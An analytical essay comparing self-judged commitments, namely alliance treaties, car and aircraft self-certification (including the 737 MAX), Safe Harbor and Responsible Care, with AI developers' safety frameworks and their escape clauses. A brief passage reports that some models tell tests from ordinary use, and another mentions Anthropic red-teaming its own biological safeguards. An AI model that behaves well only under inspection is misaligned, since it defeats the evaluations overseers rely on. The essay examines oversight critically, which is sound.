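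*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) updated the data, extended it to 2003, and found a lower fulfillment rate of 50 percent. The rate was 66 percent before 1945, reasonably close to the earlier estimate, but only 22 percent from 1945 onwards. Most of the gap between the 50 percent rate and the earlier estimate therefore comes from the added years, and the rest from revised data.

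| Study | Wars covered | What counts as keeping the promise | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Fighting alongside the ally | 27% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1944 | Doing what the treaty required | about 75% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Doing what the treaty required | 50% |

The figure for the years after 1945 looks terrible, and by one count the United States fulfilled none of its alliance commitments. Yet most American alliances survived, and countries kept asking to join them. One explanation is that wars are a biased sample, because aggressors prefer victims whose allies probably won't fight, so the firmest promises are rarely tested.

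A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are firm and would always be honoured, while the other 20 are hollow and never would be. Aggressors attack 5 percent of the countries with firm allies and 50 percent of those with hollow ones.

80 × 0.05 = 4 attacks on countries with firm allies

20 × 0.5 = 10 attacks on countries with hollow allies

4 ÷ (4 + 10) ≈ 0.29

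A researcher who studied only the wars in this example would find that allies kept 29 percent of their promises, even though 80 percent of all the promises were reliable. The 22 percent figure therefore can't be read as the chance that NATO would defend Estonia. The example doesn't show that modern alliances are reliable, because nobody knows the real proportions.

Researchers coding whether states kept their promises must also decide whether a duty arose at all. In 1982 Argentina sought support against Britain in the Falklands War under the Rio Treaty, a defence pact among American states. The United States sided with Britain, reasoning that Argentina had used force first. Whether this broke a promise depends on who decides which side was the attacker, and the treaties leave that open.

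### Troops, plans and reputation

Precise wording has not reliably made allies act. In May 1939 French generals agreed to attack Germany with their main forces soon after mobilising, and in August Britain promised Poland "all the support and assistance in its power". Both countries declared war when Germany invaded Poland, but France made only a small advance into the Saarland before withdrawing, and Britain dropped leaflets. A study that counts who entered the war would classify both promises as kept, though Poland got almost no military benefit from either.

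NATO relies much more on arrangements that governments make before any attack. Since 2017 it has stationed multinational battle groups in Poland and the Baltic states, and Germany is building up a permanent brigade in Lithuania. Joint commands assign forces to defence plans in peacetime. A government with troops in these countries could still stay out of a war there, but it would have to pull them out of a joint operation, possibly under fire, instead of just declining to send them.

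The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument for stationing troops in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The small American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but its soldiers could die there, and Schelling thought Washington could not have ignored their deaths. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast disagree in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), arguing that small forces seldom deter because an aggressor can seize its objective quickly and the deaths of a few soldiers may not bring their country into a large war. A brigade that can hold ground is more likely to deter. In both views, deterrence depends on what the troops change rather than on how the treaty describes the duty to help.

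Nieman and Gibler reach a compatible conclusion from statistical evidence. They find that an alliance's reliability depends on its members' strategic situation and their opportunities to renege, not on whether they are democracies. If they are right, a self-judged duty is best assessed by how easily its holder could get out of it when it became burdensome.

Reputation is a weaker restraint than governments often claim. *Previous commitments & future promises*, a conference paper, cites 2008 research by Gibler which found that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new alliances. But states still sign alliances with partners known to be unreliable. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* treats this as a puzzle, since such partners add less strength in a war and deter fewer enemies. A powerful country may be worth having as an ally even if there is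 a considerable risk that it won't help when needed.

Prospective allies can also respond by changing the agreement. Leppo's doctoral thesis, *Crafting Commitment*, studies how they use precise terms and joint institutions to address fears that a partner will abandon them or drag them into a war they don't want. An alliance's wording therefore depends partly on how much its members already trust each other. This makes the wording's effect hard to isolate, because comparing vague treaties with precise ones also means comparing different kinds of partners.

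### Are easier promises kept more often?

A promise that demands little should be easier to keep, and democracies seem to act on this. In alliances signed between 1815 and 2003, they tended to limit their duty to fight to specific conditions, which lowered the risk that they would have to break their word. Their apparent reliability may therefore be due partly to cautious drafting.

The results by type of treaty only partly fit the idea that states more often keep promises that require less of them. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that states kept 78 percent of their promises of neutrality, which only require them to stay out of a war, and 41 percent of their promises to defend an ally. But they kept only 37 percent of promises not to attack each other, which also seem to require very little, and 74 percent of promises to join an offensive war, which require a great deal.

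The likely reason is what the parties wanted when the time came to keep their promises. Governments often sign an offensive alliance when they already plan to fight, so keeping it suits them. Rivals sign non-aggression pacts because each fears the other, and the temptation to attack may return. Whether a state keeps a promise depends less on how much the promise demands than on how far it conflicts with the state's interests at the time.

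None of these figures separates the effect of vagueness from the effect of how much a promise demands. A promise can be vague but demanding, like one to use "all the means in their power", or exact but modest, like one to send a single ship. Vagueness also inflates compliance scores, because observers find it harder to show that anyone broke a vague promise. An AI developer that promised to "consider" delaying a dangerous model could report perfect compliance after briefly discussing a delay.

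## When does self-certification protect the public, and when does it fail?

Unlike allied governments, which both write and judge their own duties, companies under self-certification must meet a standard written by officials. But the company is the first to judge whether its product meets that standard, so a dangerous product can reach the public before anyone outside the company has examined it. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what the standard measures and who checks afterwards.

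### Car makers certify first and the government tests later

Since the 1960s, American car makers have certified their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, which set minimum performance for parts such as brakes and airbags. Under its brake standard for light vehicles, a car travelling at V km/h must be able to stop, in the basic test, within this many metres:

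S = 0.10V + 0.0060V²

A car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres. Engineers at the company and the agency can both run this test without having to judge what counts as "sufficient" braking.

The maker certifies to the dealer that the vehicle complies and attaches a label to it. NHTSA does not certify vehicles. The U.S. Code (2020) forbids issuing a certificate that the issuer would, with reasonable care, have reason to know is false. A careless maker can therefore break the law even if it believes its label is accurate.

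A certified car can still violate safety standards. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment* (2009) requires that a vehicle both meet the standards and carry a certificate. If a certified car needs 75 metres to stop, it fails the braking standard, whatever its maker believed. A maker that took reasonable care can avoid a penalty, but it still has to recall the cars.

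NHTSA checks compliance by buying new cars and testing them. Makers can use other evidence, such as simulations, to certify their cars, because the test procedures in the standards govern only the agency's own tests. NHTSA (2020) confirmed that a maker may certify a vehicle that those procedures can't test. This could matter a lot for a vehicle without a steering wheel, though it matters little for an ordinary car.

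According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, a maker whose cars fail must repair or replace them for free, or refund the price. It may also owe civil penalties, which Congress capped in 2015 at $21,000 per violation and $105 million for a related series of violations. Both caps have since risen with inflation.

The recall law contains a self-judging clause, which requires a maker to notify owners of a defect once it "decides in good faith" that the defect affects safety. In a 1983 case against General Motors, a federal court held that the duty also arises when the maker *should* have decided this, so a maker cannot escape the duty by avoiding the decision. NHTSA can also make its own finding and order a recall.

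These powers help only if somebody uses them. In the 2000s, General Motors (GM) engineers learned that the ignition switch in some models could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. NHTSA staff considered the crash pattern in 2007 and again in 2010 but opened no investigation. GM began recalling the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM paid a civil penalty of $35 million, then the legal maximum, and another $900 million to settle a criminal case.

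Many recalled cars also go unrepaired. The Congressional Research Service (2017) reports that recalls of more than a million vehicles have a completion rate of only 49 percent, partly because owners are hard to find and replacement parts run short.

European governments instead require an approved body to test each car model before it goes on sale. In *Homologation*, Twohig (2025) compares the American system to letting drivers judge for themselves whether they are sober enough to drive. But prior approval has failed too. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. European authorities had approved these cars, and researchers in West Virginia helped expose the deception by measuring emissions on the road.

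There is good evidence that American vehicle safety standards work. An NHTSA study by Charles Kahane estimated that safety technologies, many of them covered by federal standards, saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. But the estimate does not show whether manufacturers or officials should certify that vehicles meet the standards.

### What Boeing's employees judged for the regulator

Aircraft certification differs from the car system because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design before any airline can fly it. But the FAA lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking that a design meets its rules. At Boeing, these authorised representatives act for the FAA but are paid by Boeing.

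The main argument for self-certification is that companies have more technical expertise than their regulators. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a View from the Wing blog post that favours delegation, compares roughly 400 FAA certification engineers with more than 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. It had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. A similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people on board.

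The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated final approval back to Boeing (Insurance Journal, 2020). Boeing had presented the software as a modification of an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions. According to AIN (2020), this description led the FAA to concentrate on parts it considered riskier, including the larger engines and the landing gear.

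The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes what Boeing staff knew and, as far as the investigators could find, did not pass on:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test.
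- In 2013, Boeing staff decided not to describe MCAS as a "new function", because this could bring closer review and more pilot training. An authorised representative agreed.
- In 2016, an authorised representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data. Both happened in the crashes.

Democratic staff wrote this account, which is harsh towards both Boeing and the FAA. Yet they concede that not all of these failures to disclose information broke the FAA's rules, and that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation did not give Boeing's representatives enough independence.

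An honest assessment inside a company protects the public only if it reaches someone who can stop the product. The representative who raised concerns in 2016 asked the right questions, but colleagues failed to deal with them, so employees' inability to judge their employer fairly doesn't fully explain the failure. Others may have kept quiet for reasons that appear in a Boeing survey that year: 39 percent of the representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

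In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Most of the money was compensation for airlines, and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaching the settlement, but they made a new deal, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. The worldwide grounding of the aircraft cost Boeing far more than the penalty, but the prospect of such serious consequences didn't prevent the failure.

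### How Boeing got its powers back

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The House Transportation Committee (2020) wrote in a fact sheet on an earlier bill that relying on a single sensor had contradicted an existing FAA requirement. A stricter design rule would therefore not have been enough. Much of the Act concerns what the regulator learns and who may influence the people reporting to it.

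Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. Supervisors may not interfere with authorised representatives. The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour, such as how fast pilots react, before it delegates most findings that depend on those assumptions.

Even a regulator's own tests may need protection from the company's influence. The Senate Commerce Committee's investigators concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again.

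The FAA has since done more of the design work itself. When the FAA approved the MAX 7 in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, human factors and other safety-critical matters (FAA, 2026). The MAX 10 followed on 20 October and was the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 Act, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026).

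Boeing has meanwhile regained a different power, the right to issue airworthiness certificates. Each finished aircraft needs one to confirm that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA took over this power for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production defects. According to View from the Wing, FAA officials tried to return it in August 2023, but the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria and had based the 787 decision on three inspections. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) called those processes "not effective" in the title of its audit memorandum.

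The next attempt at delegation was more careful. The FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years from June 2025, according to an FAA statement. From September, Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the FAA saw comparable production quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates, so it let Boeing issue them for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. It announced the change on 17 July (FAA, 2026).

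This experiment was sensible and gave much better evidence than three inspections. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, so it had a strong reason to be careful. The experiment also covered production rather than design, and every aircraft with the original MCAS could have matched its approved design perfectly and still been dangerous. The inspector general is again reviewing FAA oversight of Boeing and other manufacturers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

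### A privacy promise that firms did not have to prove

Under the Safe Harbor agreement, which began in 2000, American companies could receive personal data from the European Union if they promised to follow seven privacy principles negotiated by the US government and the European Commission. Each company declared once a year to the US Department of Commerce that it complied, and the department put the company on a public list. If the declaration was false, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could sue the company for deception.

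In *The US Safe Harbor – Fact or Fiction?* (2008), Chris Connolly of the consultancy Galexia checked the Safe Harbor list. It had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 of the companies were current members. Of these, just 348 met even the basic requirements of the enforcement principle, which included giving people an affordable way to resolve complaints.

348 ÷ 1,109 ≈ 0.31

He also found 206 companies that falsely claimed to be members. By 2013, he had counted 427 such claims. These were among the easiest false statements for a regulator to catch, since anyone could compare a company's website with the government's list.

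The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor case in August 2009, almost nine years after the programme opened. It eventually brought 39. Most were against companies that had falsely claimed to be current members, and only the cases against Google, Facebook and Myspace were about how a company had handled people's data.

A typical settlement forbade the company to make such false claims again and imposed no fine. A company risked a penalty only if it broke the settlement. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for breaking its settlement with misleading statements about tracking users of Apple's Safari browser. For a small firm that had let its membership lapse, leaving the claim on its website until somebody complained probably made commercial sense.

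The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's approval of Safe Harbor in October 2015, mainly because of American government surveillance. The judges allowed self-certification in principle, but held that its reliability depends on "effective detection and supervision mechanisms" that let authorities identify and punish violations in practice.

AI developers can also face deception claims over their safety frameworks, but the Safe Harbor record suggests that the possibility of a lawsuit does little to protect the public when companies don't expect to be sued.

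### Do companies that promise more behave better?

Individual scandals can't show how self-regulation usually works, because investigators rarely examine companies that keep their promises. Statistical studies of pollution and accidents cover a wider range of companies.

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to adopt its codes on matters such as pollution and process safety. For many years, they assessed their own progress. No outsider had to verify it, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

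In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. They followed about 3,600 American plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's toxic emissions, weighted by how harmful the chemicals were, with the level predicted by its size and industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

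That comparison may be biased because companies chose whether to join, and those with the hardest pollution problems may have had both more reason to join and more trouble improving. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, using outside pressures on companies to estimate how membership itself affected emissions. Membership appeared to raise a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference was equal to roughly four years of the average decline.

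The same researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents. Membership reduced them by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's equipment and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, self-regulation works better where more of the harm from failure falls on the company. Both estimates depend on the assumption that the outside pressures affected pollution and accidents only through membership, which is hard to verify.

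In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied industrial plants covered by the US Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. These plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

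The results on surveillance and threats can both be true, because a company that commits when a regulator is already threatening it may only want the threat to go away, whereas regular inspections continue after a company has made its promise. The finding about poor compliers is more worrying, because the public most needs promises to change the behavior of these companies.

Regulators don't choose whom to watch at random, so plants under heavy surveillance may differ from others in ways the study missed. A 2012 study by David Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided this problem because California's workplace-safety regulator had picked some high-injury workplaces for inspection by lottery. They compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that had not been picked, and found that inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent. These inspectors enforced government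 rules rather than voluntary promises, but the result makes it more likely that outside checking itself changes conduct.

### Why the car system works better

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who declares compliance | Who checks | What a false declaration costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cars | NHTSA | The maker | NHTSA, on cars already for sale | A recall, and civil penalties if the maker was careless |
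| 737 MAX design | FAA | Boeing staff acting for the FAA, before final FAA approval | FAA, largely on Boeing's information | For Boeing, a long grounding and a $2.5 billion settlement |
| Safe Harbor | US and European authorities | The company, every year | The FTC, with no cases before 2009 | Usually an order with no fine |
| Responsible Care, early years | The trade association | The company | Nobody outside the company, as a rule | Almost nothing |

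The FAA and Safe Harbor both had an external standard, so having one does not by itself explain the difference. It also helps that car standards are easy to test against. NHTSA can buy a finished car and measure its braking distance without asking the maker anything. To find the fault in MCAS, the FAA needed to know that the software existed, how strongly it could act, and what pilots did when it went wrong, and Boeing held most of this information.

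Car failures also tend to appear early and in small numbers. A weak brake design causes scattered crashes, and drivers, insurers and lawyers may notice a pattern while most of the cars still work. This can take a long time, as it did with General Motors. Aviation failures are just as visible, but a single crash can kill everyone on board, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after two. People might never have found out that a Safe Harbor member had misused their data.

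Credible inspection can partly make up for hidden failures, but inspectors need both information and a willingness to act. The FTC had enough information to catch false claims of membership but for years did not act. The FAA was willing to check Boeing's design but didn't know what to ask. A regulator could have both and still lack a way to measure whether the product was safe, which is roughly the position with AI.

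### Where AI differs

Nobody can yet define safety for a frontier model with a formula, as regulators can for vehicle braking. A developer could honestly certify that its model scored low on a set of questions about weapons, and an inspector could confirm the score by repeating the test, but the test's weaknesses would remain. Bengio and colleagues also report in their 2026 survey that some models distinguish tests from ordinary use, so good behaviour during an inspection may not continue afterwards. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

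The first serious failure could also be much worse than a car crash. Car regulation relies on learning from failures and making the company pay for them. Neither works well if the first failure is a pandemic, and the deterrent breaks down when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a developer worth $100 billion an extra $2 billion, and that the release carries a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm to the public is

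0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion

The developer, however, can lose no more than everything it has:

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

The release is worth it for the developer but not for the public, even if a court would certainly hold the developer liable for every dollar of harm. A regulator would have to prevent the release, because no later penalty could make it unprofitable.

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user within hours, while a car maker has to contact each owner to recall a car. But the company can't withdraw copies of the model's weights that people have already downloaded, and withdrawing a model doesn't undo harm it has already caused.

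A certificate for AI would have to cover models while the company is still training and testing them, because a model can harm outsiders before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Car makers, by contrast, certify at delivery, and a prototype that fails on a test track rarely hurts anyone outside.

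## What do AI developers' safety frameworks leave to the developer's judgement?

There is no agreed standard for a safe AI model, so each developer sets its own thresholds and judges its own models against them. The best-known frameworks, published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all leave the main decisions to people inside the company.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached version 2 in April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. Google DeepMind published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

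At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide together. The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members help choose the company's directors and have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
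|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a model has reached a threshold? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer ("if we determine") | Chief executive or delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation | Google, from its own assessment |
| Who judges the safeguards sufficient? | The chief executive and the officer, who make "the ultimate determination" | Chief executive or delegate, though a board committee can reverse the decision | An internal governance body |
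| Who may amend the text? | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting the Trust | Chief executive or delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation | Google |
| Which escape clauses exist? | Firm duties to delay apply only in two competitive situations | "We may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adoption "may depend" on whether other developers adopt similar measures |

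Anthropic's most checkable promises are about procedure. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. Anyone can see whether a report appeared on time, just as Djibouti could see that France's letter gave no reasons. About once a year Anthropic must also hire an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

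Anthropic, by contrast, describes its safety goals as "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress towards them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to have an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological safeguards that worked at least as well as its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. Anthropic declared this goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run since April. It set the goal, made the comparison and judged the result itself, but it had published the standard in February, so it couldn't quietly choose an easier one afterwards.

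Anthropic and OpenAI also keep separate documents for what the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is the company's official framework under California's statute, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go further. A regulator may therefore be unable to enforce some of the promises in the table.

### A threshold that kept changing

Anthropic has to use a lot of judgement to apply its threshold for automated research, even though the threshold looks numerical. The threshold is met if the company finds either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For the second finding, it must "observe or expect" progress at double the usual rate.

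Anthropic gives an example of doubling. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which amounts to a ninefold improvement. Twice the normal rate means two years of progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81

It does not mean an 18-fold improvement. The company must also find it plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

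On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold, then clarified the new one in April and revised it in July. Under the July wording, a company making steady progress hasn't crossed the threshold, even if that progress would have slowed dramatically without AI's help.

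Anthropic has also eased requirements shortly before applying them or shortly after missing them. In 2024 it found that it had completed some tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed tests. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against the theft of model weights, it excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from the standard. It said the risks did not warrant protection against such insiders. Each change may have been sensible, but a company that can loosen a rule just before it has to comply is in much the same position as Hobbes's sovereign. Anthropic promises only to publish an amendment by the day it takes effect.

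METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, disputed one of Anthropic's judgements after the July revision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

A related METR investigation estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes 2, so the estimate doesn't show whether progress had doubled. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed, according to a comment reproduced in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D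 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic then told investors, in a filing on 10 November, that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

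Anthropic appears to have judged honestly here, but it also had a legal reason to be candid, because it was about to sell shares to the public and investors can sue over a misleading filing. It had also told investors that it had sometimes been slow to notice a significant acceleration and might miss one in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

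The finding did not require Anthropic to stop. Once the threshold is crossed, the company must get an outside review if it has also cut important information from its public Risk Report. Whether it must delay a model depends on what its competitors are doing.

### What happens when a rival is less careful

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the words "we may adjust our requirements". They also objected that the same revision no longer required tests of a model's ability to spread disinformation. A developer can avoid a difficult judgement about a risk by removing that risk from its framework.

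OpenAI may use the clause only if the overall level of risk does not increase, as The Decoder noted. Version 2 also requires the company to confirm that a rival has released such a system, announce any adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. An outsider could check the release and the announcement, but would find it much harder to contest OpenAI's view of the overall risk or its comparison of two sets of safeguards that are both partly secret.

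Anthropic's escape clause became broader over time. The first version of its policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The policy's main promise, not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, remained in place.

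The February 2026 rewrite dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, it said, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before it had to act on it, much as League members relaxed their duty to impose sanctions years before Italy invaded Ethiopia.

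Two firm duties to delay remain:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a model that crosses the research threshold, or soon will, and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments for safety. It must then delay until it matches their protections.

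The standards of proof favour continuing development over delaying it. Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when there is clear evidence that it has a lead, but ends as soon as the company stops believing it does. If it thought a rival had an even chance of catching up within three months, it would have no duty to wait. A single careless competitor cancels the other duty. Neither duty therefore applies in a close race in which at least one company cuts corners, which is where a promise to delay would matter most to the public.

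In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances where it deemed pauses "appropriate". The July version adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. These statements are a useful sign of Anthropic's intentions, but the clarification doesn't require it to do anything, because a company was always free to pause.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI defends part of the change. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice, and it values the new reports. But the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and GovAI worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin is more critical. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he lists the loss of the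 unilateral commitments among the ways Anthropic has fallen short of its principles.

Anthropic's argument is a good reason to make a conditional promise, but a weaker reason to replace an unconditional one. Employees, customers and governments may have relied on the original promise, and the incentive to keep up with rivals was already obvious in 2023. Replacing the promise also makes the next one less credible. OpenAI's clause handles the same problem with less damage because it keeps the ordinary duty and requires the company to announce a departure from it. Anthropic has one comparable safeguard, which requires both the board and the Trust to approve any decision it justifies mainly by arguing that its models add little to the risks that other developers create.

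### Who would judge a slowdown?

A coordinated slowdown would address Anthropic's complaint that it cannot act alone. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September 2026, proposing that developers coordinate their pace, admit outside evaluators and support cooperation between governments. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

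Companies that agree to slow AI development must first be able to measure its pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Each company would report on itself unless an outsider took the measurements.

Whether a company had kept the agreement could depend on the measure used. METR found that model scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which is one measure of acceleration at Anthropic. Employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If the developers had agreed not to exceed three times their old speed, Anthropic would be well within the limit by the first measure and at four times the limit by the second. Anthropic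 could fairly argue that staff productivity is only one part of progress, but a rival might not accept this.

Each company would also have to judge the others. Anthropic would need to decide whether its competitors' safety arguments were strong enough to trigger its own duty to delay. OpenAI would decide whether a rival's release justified lowering its own safeguards, and Google would decide whether enough of the industry had adopted similar protections. One company's mistake could affect another's judgement. If OpenAI wrongly concluded that Google was cheating and relaxed its safeguards, Anthropic would have good reason to think that not every competitor was careful.

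Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to apply its clauses about competitors and will have to use its "best judgment". League of Nations members had better information in 1935 because the presence of Italian troops in Ethiopia was plain to see, whereas outsiders can see far less of a training run inside a private data centre.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require testing by government agencies or licensed organisations and let regulators block both commercial releases and internal training, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This would take the final judgement away from the companies, including his own, Anthropic. Meanwhile, Anthropic planned to produce its own policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development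 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### How frameworks and earlier promises score

Lily Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), compared twelve developers' frameworks with risk management in safety-critical industries. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, covering how the company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent.

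Almost none of the companies gave a number for how much risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, which leaves more to their own judgement. If a framework sets no limit on risk, a reviewer can call nearly any remaining risk acceptable without contradicting it.

These scores measure only the texts, so a developer could raise its score by publishing a detailed policy even if it then ignored it. The study also predates Anthropic's February rewrite, so it can't show whether the new version is better or worse.

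The evidence on companies' conduct comes from an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. These included testing models before release, protecting their weights and helping people to recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

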